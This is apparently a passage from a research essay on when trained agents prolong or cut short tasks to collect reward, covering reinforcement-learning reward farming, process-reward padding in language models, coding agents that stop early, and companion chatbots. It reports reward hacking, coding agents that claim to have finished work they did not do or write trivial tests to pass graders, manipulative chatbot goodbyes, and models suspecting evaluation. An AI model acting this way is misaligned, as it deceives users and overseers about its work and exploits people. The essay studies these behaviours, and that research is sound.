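Real records of when people finish a task also make it hard to tell present bias from waiting for an easier day. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) compares two people who have 30 days to pay a parking fine. The trouble of paying varies randomly from day to day, so either may wait for an easier day. One has no present bias, while the other gives future costs a weight of 0.8 and knows it. If their patterns of daily trouble differ slightly, their chances of paying on any given day differ by less than half a percent. If the fine is still unpaid on the last day, each has about a 73 percent chance of paying it then. A rush before the deadline is therefore weak evidence of present bias.

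Heidhues and Strack prove that this problem is general. If someone's chance of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches, any degree of present bias can explain the record, given a suitable pattern of daily costs and benefits. This holds whether the person is fully naive or fully sophisticated.

Assumptions about that pattern can therefore determine the answer. In another of their examples, a person has no present bias, so the true weight on future costs is 1. An analyst who knows the average and spread of the daily payoffs but assumes the wrong distribution shape estimates a weight between 0.56 and 0.82.

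Asking people each day how much they would pay to keep the option of waiting helps show why they are delaying. If they are waiting for an easier day, this amount should fall quickly near the deadline, because few chances remain. In one example, five days of answers reveal almost nothing about present bias, but twenty days give a precise estimate if the analyst already knows the person's ordinary discount factor.

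## What trained agents have learned to do

A trained agent's reward is a known formula, so a researcher can often calculate whether prolonging a task earns more than finishing it. With a person who puts off a task, an observer has to guess at the costs and rewards. If prolonging the task earns the agent more, the reward encourages the delay, and a better learning algorithm will only make the agent delay more reliably. If finishing earns more but the agent still prolongs the task, it has failed to learn its best policy, and changing the training may be enough to fix it.

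### An enemy and a television

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and clears a level by landing on all of them. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents to play it with an evolution strategy. This method makes hundreds of slightly altered copies of an agent, lets each one play a game and combines the highest scorers. One agent collected some points and then stopped trying to clear the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points to win a life back, so it kept doing this.

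This was farming, but it may not have been prolongation, because clearing a level leads to another level with more points to win. It probably wasn't the best policy either, since another agent found a bug that brought it close to a million points within the 25,000-step limit, although this worked in only 8 of 30 test games. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't report what the baiting agent scored or what it could have earned by clearing levels, so we can't tell whether baiting beat ordinary play. They do report that their agents often got stuck for long periods on strategies that were only locally optimal.

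Curiosity can also distract an agent from its task. When a task rarely gives any reward, designers sometimes add a bonus for surprise, which the agent earns when it fails to predict what it will see next. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) describes a thought experiment in which such an agent is searching a maze for a valuable item and comes across a television. Each press of the remote control switches to a random channel, so the agent can never predict the next picture, and every press earns a bonus. The agent can keep earning this bonus after the rest of the maze has become predictable. Savinov and Lillicrap argue that it would stay at the television forever, and compare this to procrastination.

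*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) reports a real version of the experiment, in which researchers added a television and an action that changed the channel to a simulated maze. The television drastically slowed learning, but with enough training the agents sometimes still learned to reach the task's reward consistently. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) overstate this result in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* when they describe the agent as switching channels forever.

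In one set of experiments, agents explored random mazes, earning 10 points each time they reached a goal and then starting again from somewhere else. They also had a gun, which was no help. Agents that earned a bonus for being surprised learned to fire it until they ran out of ammunition, apparently because they couldn't predict what the shots would look like. When the goals were far away, these agents averaged 11.2 points, compared with 8.6 for agents with no bonus and 24.7 for agents that instead earned a bonus for reaching places many steps from anything they remembered.

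Savinov and colleagues don't report how much bonus the firing earned, so it could have been either the best policy or a failure to learn a better one. Reaching a goal in these mazes didn't end the episode, so the firing wasn't a way to avoid ending it. In a simpler maze, where the agents had no gun, reaching the goal did end the episode and the bonus with it. Agents with either type of bonus still learned to reach the goal every time. An agent therefore won't necessarily prolong a task just because finishing it cuts off a source of reward.

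### Too much praise

People who train agents by hand can create a source of reward without meaning to. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied agents whose only reward came from a person watching them, who pressed one key for +1 and another for −1. Trainers tend to give more positive reward than negative. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 did so, including eight whose agents were playing Tetris very badly.

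Suppose a trainer is teaching an agent to walk to a goal, and praises good steps more than she punishes bad ones. The agent can keep collecting praise by walking round any loop that brings more praise than punishment, which Knox and Stone call a *positive circuit*. If reaching the goal ends the episode, it also ends the praise, so the agent, like the worker, has a reason not to finish. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a loop that brings an average of half a point per step is worth about 50 points, so the reward at the goal would have to be worth about fifty presses of the praise key. Without discounting, no finite reward at the goal would be enough.

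They first tested this with a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They used earlier training sessions to model the reward that each of 19 people would give, then trained agents on these models with different discount factors (γ). At γ = 1, none of the 19 agents reached the top within the 400 steps allowed. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them had the worst possible result. Yet with all 19 models, the agent collected more predicted praise per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, where it considered only the next reward. The far-sighted agents had learned to earn praise, which would have stopped if they had reached the top.

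Those trainers had taught short-sighted agents, and they might have given different rewards to far-sighted ones. Knox and Stone therefore had people train agents live, each with one of five discount factors, to cross a grid of 30 squares. The program updated its plan about 40 times per step, so it stayed close to the best policy for the reward it had learned. Agents with higher discount factors reached the goal less often. The rewards given by 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one positive circuit.

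Some trainers noticed the problem and adapted. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most trainers gave more punishment than praise, and a trainer at 0.9 complained that only the punishment key had any effect. But half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment still created a positive circuit.

### When the goal is not the end

Knox and Stone then repeated the grid experiment with one change. When an agent reached the goal, it went back to the start and its later rewards still counted. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 agents now reached the goal five times within 300 steps. The discount factor made no clear difference as long as it was below 1.

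Finishing the task no longer cut off the agents' reward. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends, because the agent collects the extra amount whatever it does, but if the task can end, the extra amount rewards the agent for keeping it going.

Making an agent short-sighted also stops it from circling, but then the trainer has to teach it every step. After training, Knox and Stone blocked the usual route with an obstacle. Of the 19 successful agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99, 9 found another way to the goal, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values.

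The never-ending version worked much worse for agents that planned mostly around their current position, as many learning algorithms do. At γ = 0.99, they typically took 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for agents that planned over the whole grid. Knox and Stone suspect that praise made the familiar squares look valuable, while distant squares kept their starting value of zero because the program hadn't considered them. If so, these agents stayed near the start because they had failed to learn, not because staying there earned more reward.

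Poor planning can also help an agent finish its task. In another experiment, the episode ended when the agent reached the goal or fell into a pit. More agents reached the goal at least ten times with the weaker planner than with the stronger one, probably because they were worse at finding positive circuits. This evidence is weak because only about 15 people trained each type of agent, but it illustrates why a trained agent may finish its task even if its reward favours prolonging it.

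### Needs that grow back

Metoyer provides the most detailed evidence that an agent can keep collecting reward from one source even when finishing the task would earn more. In the main task, a small maze, agents had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, minus a small deduction for time. To help them learn, the agents also had three artificial needs (to explore, to grasp things and to open doors) and earned a reward for relieving them.

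Each need starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount g per step, up to a maximum of 1. Picking something up resets the need to grasp to zero, and opening or closing the door does the same for the need to open doors. Each new view of the maze reduces the need to explore by 0.1. The agent's *drive*, D, is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. At each step, the agent's reward from its needs is how much D has fallen since the previous step.

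An agent can renew its need to grasp, and so earn reward again, by dropping the key and picking it up later, but it loses reward while the need grows back. Suppose the need grows by g = 1/30 per step and is zero because the agent has just picked up the key. If the agent drops the key and picks it up again once the need reaches 0.5, it earns 0.25, but it has already lost 0.25 over the 15 steps in which the need was growing.

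The same cancellation limits the total. Without discounting, the rewards from needs over an episode of T steps add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

Every drive in between cancels out. The final drive can't be below zero, so the agent can't earn more than its starting drive of 0.75, however often it relieves its needs. With discounting, the total is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^{T−2}D_{T−1}) − γ^{T−1}D_T,

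which can't exceed 0.75 either, because everything after D₀ only subtracts from it. Discounting makes farming less attractive here, because each need grows before the agent relieves it, so the cost counts for more than the relief.

An agent that never reaches the goal therefore earns at most 0.75. Reaching it by a typical shortest route of 17 steps earns about 0.83 at γ = 0.99, but the needs also change on the way and can reduce the total if they grow quickly. Metoyer replayed the shortest solution on 200 maze layouts to check this. The total was at least 0.989 on every layout at every growth rate up to 1/30, so finishing earned more than an agent could get without finishing.

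At a growth rate of 1/20, the shortest route earned no more than 0.75 on 35 of the 200 layouts. If the agent dropped the key once on the way and picked it up again, it could earn at least 0.966 on every layout. The best route tested nearly always included this single repeat, so a good policy can include a little farming and still finish the task.

### Farming at a loss

The agents learned with PPO, the same algorithm that stayed too long in the foraging experiment of Fonseca and colleagues. Metoyer counted an agent as a farmer if it failed to reach the goal reliably and repeated rewarded pick-ups or door movements more than five times per episode. The faster the needs grew, the more agents farmed:

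| Growth per step | Agents that farmed |
|---|---|
| 1/640 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/60 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 9 of 20 |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 |

In an earlier round with a slightly different definition, no agents out of 10 farmed at 1/80 and all 10 did at 1/20.

These agents earned less reward by farming than they could have by finishing. On the same 200 layouts, nine farmers trained at a growth rate of 1/20 had an average return of −0.936. Their best episode that didn't reach the goal returned −0.535, while a good route to the goal earned at least 0.966. At 1/30, where 18 of 20 agents farmed, Metoyer didn't measure the farmers' returns, but the proof shows they could be at most 0.75, below the 0.989 or more available from finishing.

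The farmers did badly because they looked after only one of their needs. In recorded episodes, 48 to 63 percent of their actions were picking things up or dropping them. This kept the need to grasp low, while the other two needs stayed close to their maximum.

Metoyer also tested an uncapped bonus that gave a fixed reward for every pick-up, including repeats. All 20 agents farmed it, picking things up about 297 times per episode and collecting about 77 points in bonuses, or roughly 0.12 points per step. At γ = 0.99, a steady reward of 0.12 per step is worth about 12 points, while reaching the goal early gives at most 1 point plus the few bonuses collected on the way.

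### The same reward with different training

The farmers with the uncapped bonus also trained without *advantage normalization*, unlike those in the table. PPO gives each action an advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected. Normalization rescales the advantages in each small batch of experience so that their typical size is the same in every batch.

Across two rounds and three bonus sizes, at a growth rate of 1/40, 36 of 80 agents farmed when trained with normalization. None of the 80 agents trained without it farmed, and all of them reached the goal reliably. Both groups had the same rewards, so the difference must have come from how the agents learned.

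This also allows a fairer comparison with the uncapped bonus. Without normalization, all 20 agents farmed when farming was profitable, and none of the 80 agents did when the total was capped.

Normalization may encourage farming by magnifying the effect of small rewards. If the agent doesn't reach the goal in a batch, picking up the key again may be the best thing that happens, and normalization gives it as much influence on the policy as reaching the goal would have in another batch. Metoyer didn't test this explanation.

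Turning normalization off isn't a general solution. When agents had only the reward for reaching the goal, 11 of 20 learned the task with normalization and none of 20 did without it. Metoyer therefore advises against turning it off.

### A second maze and some failed predictions

Farming didn't last in a second maze, where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Metoyer trained 80 agents with needs in this maze, at growth rates up to 1/20, and all of them learned the task. Early in training, many picked up the key repeatedly. At the fastest growth rate with normalization, the typical agent's pick-ups peaked at about 28 per episode, compared with about 6 for agents without needs. By the end of training, the typical agent picked up the key only once or twice.

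Metoyer had expected 12 of 20 agents to farm at the fastest growth rate, but this prediction failed. Metoyer wrote down the predictions for each round of experiments before the test runs, and the results failed to support 9 of the 23 hypotheses.

One failed hypothesis was that a formula could predict how tempting farming would be. The formula used the growth rate, the discount factor γ and the size of the bonus to calculate how much an agent would save by dropping the key and picking it up again. At a growth rate of 1/40, reducing γ from 0.99 to 0.95 made the calculated temptation much lower, so Metoyer predicted that at most 2 of 10 agents would farm. Seven did, the same number as at 0.99. At a growth rate of 1/80, a larger bonus raised the calculated temptation to its level at 1/40, but none of the 10 agents farmed.

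These groups are small, but they contrast sharply with human praise. A lower discount factor helped agents reach the goal when circling earned more than finishing, but made no difference when farming earned less than finishing. Farming rose with the growth rate, but the formula did not account for the increase.

Metoyer had also suspected that agents got stuck because they learned to farm before they first found the goal. In a test of this idea, 20 agents began their early episodes in the same room as the goal. Ten of them still farmed, compared with 9 of 20 that started in the usual place. Finding the goal early was therefore not enough to prevent farming, and it may not be why the agents in the second maze avoided it.

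### Satisfied agents that never finish

Some agents could reset their own reward signal with an action that set all their needs to zero. These agents almost never learned the task. They used nearly all of the 640 steps in each episode, so an observer might think they were prolonging the task to keep using the resets.

But prolonging the episode gained the agents very little. Metoyer found that they earned between 0.69 and 0.72 points from their needs, already close to the cap of 0.75. The best policy tested was to reset the needs once or twice and then go to the goal, which earned at least 1.46. Most of the agents chose their actions almost at random. They picked up the key in at least 73 percent of episodes but opened the door in at most 17 percent.

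Metoyer suggests that near-random behavior was enough to keep the needs low. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would reset its needs about 91 times in a full episode, and these frequent small rewards may have drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal. This hypothesis is also untested.

A large enough penalty for each reset solved the problem. With no penalty, 1 of 20 agents learned the task. With a penalty of 0.01 points, 3 did, and with 0.1 points, all 20 did. In a simplified version of the maze, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011 points. This fits the change in the agents' behavior between 0.01 and 0.1. Metoyer had predicted that most agents would keep resetting their needs at a penalty of 0.1, so the optimal policy was the better guide here.

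These experiments also show that a researcher can easily mistake incompetence for farming. An agent that hasn't learned the task has long episodes, during which it may pick up the key more than five times by accident. Metoyer's rule twice labelled such agents as farmers, including some that earned nothing for repeated pick-ups.

### What the best policy predicts

The theory of optimal policies is most reliable when it predicts that agents will prolong a task. When a loop clearly earned more reward than finishing, most agents that could learn or plan well ended up in it, as the car and the uncapped bonus show. The theory also correctly predicted that agents would stop avoiding the goal if reaching it no longer cut off their rewards. A designer who calculates that prolonging the task earns more reward than finishing it should therefore expect agents to prolong it, and shouldn't rely on better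 training to prevent this.

A calculation showing that finishing yields more reward gives much less assurance. Capping the reward from needs removed any incentive to abandon the maze, but 18 of 20 agents still abandoned it. The theory doesn't explain how an agent comes to prefer one policy over another. This can depend on which states the agent visits, how its algorithm scales rewards and how it values places it has never been. How an algorithm handles the end of an episode can also matter, as with survival bias in imitation learning.

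Researchers can test for these causes by changing something that doesn't affect the best policy. If farming disappears when they switch off normalization or improve the planner, the reward alone wasn't responsible. Training for longer is a less reliable test. The agents in the second maze stopped their repeated pick-ups as they learned, but many in the first were still farming at a loss after two million steps.

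## Language models paid by the step, and agents under evaluation

Developers often train language models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and give a reward only if the final answer is right. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes this kind of training as giving the reward at the end of the episode, typically with a discount factor of 1. The model has no source of reward to keep alive, because nothing it writes before the answer earns a reward.

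A single reward for a long solution gives little information about which steps helped. Some developers therefore use *process rewards*, which are rewards for intermediate steps. A second model, called a *process reward model*, scores each step, usually for correctness, and the model in training receives these scores as rewards.

### Adding up the scores

Whether extra steps increase the total reward depends on how the training program combines the step scores. Suppose a correct step scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0. The table compares a ten-step solution with a padded version and a version that merges all ten steps into one, which the scorer accepts as correct.

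| Solution | Sum of scores | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, 2 of them wrong | 8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 20 steps, 2 of them wrong | 18 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 long step | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Summing the step scores meets all three conditions for prolongation. Each correct step earns reward, ending the response ends the reward, and the model decides when to end it, up to a token limit. Without discounting, extra steps can soon earn more than the answer. For example, if steps earn 0.5 on average and a right answer earns 1, three extra steps earn 1.5.

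Averaging the step scores removes the unlimited gain from padding a solution with extra steps, because the average can't exceed 1. Extra correct steps still raise the average of a solution that contains mistakes, but not of a perfect one. Counting only the lowest score makes padding useless. Under either rule, a model can still score well by writing one long step if the scorer misses the mistakes inside it.

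### Thinking without solving

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on steps that people had labelled as correct or incorrect. They used its scores to train several open language models from the Qwen2.5 family on about 8,000 mathematics problems, and compared summing the step scores with a rule close to taking the lowest one.

Training on the summed scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average result on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 percent before training to around 30 percent. With process rewards under the lowest-score rule, the average rose to 49.3 percent instead.

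In one of their examples, the response had three steps of thinking about the problem, followed by six steps of solution. The thinking steps scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The solution contained errors, and its six scores added up to −0.17. The whole response therefore earned 2.54, while stopping after the thinking would have earned 2.71. Training on such sums made thinking steps more likely and incorrect solution steps less likely, and the model learned to think about problems without solving them.

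This model avoided completing its task mainly because wrong steps reduced its reward, so it is more like the debtor who puts off a loss than the worker who protects her wage. A model whose solution steps were mostly right would have received more reward by writing them out.

Other details of the reward calculation led to responses with very few steps. Training programs usually compare each response with others to the same problem. When Cheng and colleagues did this by subtracting an average score for every step, each additional step counted against a response, and the model put its whole solution into a single step. Under the lowest-score rule with no reward for right answers, the model eventually replied with phrases such as "Thank you" or with nothing. The scorer bases each score only on the text up to that point, so it gave these openings high scores even though no solution followed.

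### Inflated steps

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found that averaging can make solutions longer in practice too. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 17,000 problems, with 16 attempts at each. In one version, an attempt earned 0.6 if the process reward model judged the solution correct overall, plus 0.4 times the share of steps it judged correct.

The number of steps in the model's solutions rose steadily during training, as the model broke simple operations into smaller ones. It solved one problem in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270, where it spread basic additions over several steps. This *step inflation* didn't help the model learn. This reward formula gave the lowest test accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

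The reward for padding is small. If two steps were wrong in both versions, going from 19 steps to 39 would add about 0.02. But the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the scorer accepts all 16 solutions in a group, and half of them earn 0.02 more because of padding. After rescaling, the padded attempts have an advantage of +1 and the others have −1, the same values as if half the solutions had been right and half wrong.

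Unprofitable farming also occurred with the same kind of rescaling in Metoyer's maze. Rescaling may have increased the padding here too, but Rahman and colleagues rescaled rewards in all four formulas, so their comparison can't show whether it did.

Step counts also grew under a formula meant to credit the right steps, which ignored correct steps in failed solutions and incorrect steps in successful ones. The process reward model judged long solutions poorly and marked few of their steps as wrong, so the language model could keep adding steps without losing much credit. Rahman and colleagues saw this growth only when they left out a penalty for extra steps.

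A formula from earlier work had the opposite effect, and models trained with it learned to put the whole solution into one step. The formula divides each step's score by the number of steps, so a perfect solution's scores add up to 1 however long it is. It then subtracts from each step's score the average over all the steps in all the attempts. If one perfect solution has ten steps worth 0.1 each and another has a single step worth 1, the average over the eleven steps is 0.18. After the subtraction, the ten-step solution's scores total −0.82 and the one-step solution's score is +0.82.

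A model that inflates its number of steps delays the end of its response but still has an incentive to finish, because most of the reward depends on the whole solution. Under the averaging formula, it also can't keep earning reward for every further step, because the step scores can add at most 0.4 in total.

### Repeated text

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) report the closest results to prolongation in *Linking Process to Outcome*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 57,000 problems, using summed step scores and a discount factor of 1. In these runs, the model was rewarded for its steps but received no separate reward for a right answer.

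With two existing types of process reward model, reward rose quickly while accuracy fell. The responses became very long and repetitive. Zhang and colleagues measured repetition as the share of two-word or three-word sequences that had already appeared in the response, and this share came close to its maximum of 1.

In one example, the model had to find the sum of the first nine terms of a sequence. It worked through most of the calculation, got the last line wrong and started again. It then wrote the heading for the same calculation several times, and the response eventually broke down into fragments such as "Let9".

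This model earned more as its responses grew longer, and it had nothing to gain from finishing. But the experiment doesn't show that it repeated itself because repetition earned more reward. Cheng and colleagues saw repetition spread even under a rule that kept the reward close to the lowest step score, so that extra steps could add almost nothing. In that run, the program that checked final answers began to accept some long, repetitive responses as correct. Each earned the full reward for a right answer, and training collapsed within five steps. A model can therefore learn to repeat itself because repetition happened to appear in responses that the checker accepted.

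Zhang and colleagues also designed their own reward model, and the model they trained with it did not fall into repetition. The reward model scores each step by the logarithm of the probability that the step is sound, given that the earlier steps were sound. They credit its success to the link between each step and the final answer. The sign of the scores may matter just as much, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so an extra step can't raise the total. If each step has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, a hundred extra steps lower the total by about 1 point.

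Repetition can also inflate scores based on comparison with a human example. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to judge which of two answers is better and to write critiques explaining why. The models earned extra reward when their critiques resembled human-written ones. Late in training, the responses became excessively long and repeated identical critiques. The reward for critiques rose, while the reward for choosing the better answer fell.

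Dilution could explain this. Suppose a model writes four critiques and only one matches a human critique. If it writes that one five times and the scorer counts every copy, five of the eight critiques match. Wang and colleagues responded by telling the scorer to check for repeated arguments first. They don't report how much longer the responses became or how often the model repeated arguments.

### What would count as prolongation in an evaluation

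Evaluators test language models as agents by giving them tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and tasks that take many turns. The model doesn't usually learn during the test. Any reward offered in the test is therefore a number in the prompt or in the final score, and it can affect behavior only if the model takes it into account. A model might also prolong a task out of habit if doing so earned reward during training.

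A delay counts as prolongation here only if the agent is able to finish the task and holds back to keep earnings that finishing would end. As with the four workers who put off the same job, an observer can't tell the cause of a delay from its length.

Some agents fail to finish a task just because they get stuck. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) compares an agent before and after an edit, on the same task with the same random seed. In one pair of runs, the two replies began with the same 135 words. The edited agent then acted, while the original, which got no reward for writing more, kept generating questions about what the task meant until it reached its 512-token limit and the system cut it off.

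An agent may also take longer because it is checking its work. Zhang and colleagues counted phrases such as "let's check" in their models' responses. With their own reward model, these phrases became more common as accuracy improved. An evaluator can similarly look at whether an agent's extra turns improved the result.

### Tests that reward waiting

In other tests, waiting is the right choice. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children one treat now or two later. At each of 20 steps, an agent could either wait or claim a reward of 1 and end the episode. If it waited until the end, it received 2.

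Waiting is the better plan for any agent with a discount factor above about 0.966, where 2 points after 20 steps are worth 1 point now. Agents waited to the end in about 83 percent of 84,540 runs with eight models. Most of the models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, were fairly old by 2026.

The agents that claimed early may not have been impatient either, since the prompts assigned many of them a character, such as a child or someone who craves sweets. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) reports a similar test of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which waited to the end in 75.9 percent of 19,200 runs. When the researchers removed the characters' ages and cravings, nearly all the agents waited.

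The reasons agents gave for claiming also fit the characters they played. Bogdanov and colleagues found that agents playing children cited impulse or craving in 54 percent of their explanations, while agents playing older people weighed pros and cons in 64 percent of theirs. Agents that gave up late often mentioned fatigue, although nothing in the test could tire them.

These agents had no reward source to protect, because they earned nothing for each step they waited. They waited for a larger completion reward, like the worker whose job pays more on later days. The results therefore don't show whether the same models would give up a completion reward to keep earning a reward at each step.

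### Direct cases are scarce

Clear cases of a language-model agent delaying a task it could finish in order to keep collecting reward appear to be very rare, or at least rarely reported. Three examples come close. Language models farmed reward in the gridworld boat race by stepping back and forth, but that race had no finish line. The models in GovSim had a lake to conserve but no task to complete. The models that repeated themselves under summed scores may not have been able to solve their problems.

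This doesn't show that agents wouldn't prolong tasks if that earned them more reward. Common forms of training and evaluation give them little opportunity to do so, because they reward the final result and not the time spent on it. An evaluator who accidentally rewarded longer runs could easily overlook the behavior, because a run that reaches its turn limit looks like a failure and the evaluator may record only that the agent didn't finish.

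### Agents that stop too soon

Users of coding agents have complained about the opposite problem. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Nolan (2026) recounts a case described by computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 80 files to check and fix. The agent supplied a full report and said it had dealt with all 80, but it had opened only 11.

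That is a second-hand story about one user. Nolan also describes an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions by Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group of the chip company AMD. She concluded that the tool had become "lazy", ending its reasoning early and choosing the easiest actions over the best ones. Anthropic attributed this to several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

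In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu, who has trained and evaluated such agents, describes how they stop early. An agent reasons about which tests the evaluation will probably run, writes a couple of easy tests of its own, and declares the task done as soon as they pass. It settles for what it thinks the grader will accept, without altering the real tests or copying in the expected answers.

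Fu illustrates this with a DeepMind experiment in which an agent had to write tests before writing a program. The agent wrote a test that checked whether an empty list as input produces an empty list as output. Then it wrote a program that always returns an empty list, which passed the test but failed on almost everything else.

Fu adds that early stopping tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable, and that Anthropic has called this "agentic laziness". These are a practitioner's observations and don't include a rate, but together with the audit they make it hard to dismiss the 80 files as an isolated accident.

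### Why a reward at the end favors stopping early

An agent rewarded only at the end of a task gains nothing by stalling, but the reward doesn't by itself give it a reason to stop. Without discounting or a penalty per step, its best plan is to keep working as long as more work raises its chance of passing even slightly. Whether more work raises that chance depends on the grader.

An agent's incentive to finish depends on how well the grader checks its work. If the grader reads only the final report, the agent with 80 files earns nothing by fixing the remaining 69. If the grader opens one file at random, the agent passes only 14 percent of the time after fixing 11 files, and each further file it fixes adds 1.25 percentage points.

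Even a small penalty per step can then determine whether an agent does better to stop or continue. Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of earning a reward of 1, and twenty more steps would raise this to 92 percent. If each step carries a penalty of 0.002, the extra work loses 0.04 and gains an expected 0.02, so the agent does better to stop. If each step earned a reward of 0.002 instead, the agent would do better to continue even if the extra work didn't improve its chance of success.

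Developers have good reasons to impose such penalties. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Nolan that developers train models to solve problems without using too much computing power, and that this can conflict with what users ask for. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, described opposing pressures on the length of answers. Human graders tended to prefer longer answers, so models learned to write more. Developers then trained models to be concise because long answers cost more, and if they push too hard, models do less than users asked.

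On long tasks, success may also be too rare to learn from. Many training programs compare a group of attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds 1 percent of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no success about 92 percent of the time. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) notes that when every attempt fails, a pass-or-fail reward gives the training program nothing to compare. An agent that gives up after five steps gets the same reward of zero as one that works for five hundred and fails. With even a slight penalty per step, the agent that gives up early gets a higher reward, so training can strengthen the habit of abandoning long tasks.

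Early stopping is therefore not evidence that an agent would refuse to prolong a task. If its work is checked only weakly, the same agent might stop early when paid by the job and prolong the task when paid by the hour.

### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Companion chatbots, which companies market as friends or partners, seem to be a more direct example of prolongation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps, including Replika and Character.ai. In each of 1,200 conversations, they had GPT-4o play the user, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye.

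When users said goodbye, the chatbot responded with one of six manipulative tactics in 37 percent of cases. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some used the language of physical restraint. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased people's engagement after they said goodbye by up to 14 times.

The company is in a similar position to the hourly repairer. Many of these apps make money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so the company can earn more if the user keeps talking instead of saying goodbye. But that money goes to the company, and the model may never have been rewarded for prolonging conversations. De Freitas and colleagues examined the apps' messages, which don't show how the models were trained.

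The same reply could have several causes. The developer might have rewarded the model for long conversations. The model might also have learned from novels and online chats in which people beg each other to stay, or the company might have instructed it to play a clingy character. Only in the first case did the model learn to keep a source of reward alive. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need the training records and instructions, or copies of the model from before and after it was trained on engagement.

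The tactics may not serve the company well. People stayed in the conversation because they were angry or curious, not because they enjoyed it, and the tactics made them more inclined to leave the app for good and to speak badly of it. A chatbot that maximised the length of each conversation could therefore reduce the total time people spend with it.

### A test that isolates the motive

To test whether an agent delays finishing a task so that it can keep collecting reward, an experimenter should change only whether finishing stops the reward. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug, and an automatic test shows when the fix works. The agent can normally fix the bug by its fifth turn, but it always gets 50 turns and can submit its work on any of them.

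The agent earns 1 point per turn, except on the turn when it submits. Submitting a working fix earns 10 points, minus 0.1 points for each turn after the fifth. The per-turn points stop once the agent submits in one version, and continue until the fiftieth turn in the other.

| Version | Total for submitting on turn 5 | Total for submitting on turn 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting stops the points | 14 | 54.5 |
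| The points continue | 59 | 54.5 |

An agent that maximises its points would submit at the last moment in the first version and as soon as it could in the second. The experimenter counts the turns between the first working fix and its submission, and compares the two versions. An agent that gets stuck should get stuck about equally often in both. The agent also gets all its remaining turns in both versions, so a wish to keep running can't explain a difference between them.

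Checking needs more care to interpret, because a thorough agent may also do more of it while the points keep coming. The experimenter should therefore look at what the agent does in the extra turns. Running the same passing test thirty times, for example, doesn't improve the fix.

The wording of the prompt matters too. An agent told to earn as many points as possible is only following instructions if it delays the fix. A more revealing test would be to ask the agent to finish the fix as soon as possible and mention the points only as a fact about the system. An agent that still delayed would be putting its points ahead of the request.

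If an agent submits promptly in both versions, it may not have worked out that delaying earns more reward. The experimenter can check this by asking separate copies of the model to calculate the totals, though Borah's kings show that a model can answer such questions correctly and still not act on the answer. The agent might also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. In an OpenAI experiment that Fu cites, a model mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 2 percent of alignment tests, and this rose to 20.6 percent during ordinary training on capabilities.

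An agent that finishes promptly might also have learned in training to ignore points that it only reads about. To study what rewards teach, the experimenter could train two copies of one model, one in each version, with the points as real rewards. This would repeat Knox and Stone's comparison, in which agents reached the goal far more often once reaching it no longer cut off their reward. The experimenter would then give both copies new bugs to fix, without points. If only the copy trained in the first version still held back its finished work, it would have learned to do so from a reward that stopped on completion.

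## How the end of an episode is defined

Designers also decide in ordinary training whether finishing a task stops the agent's reward, often without realizing it. The reward after a terminal state is usually zero, so ending an episode lowers the agent's total reward if further steps would have earned positive reward, and raises it if they would have earned negative reward.

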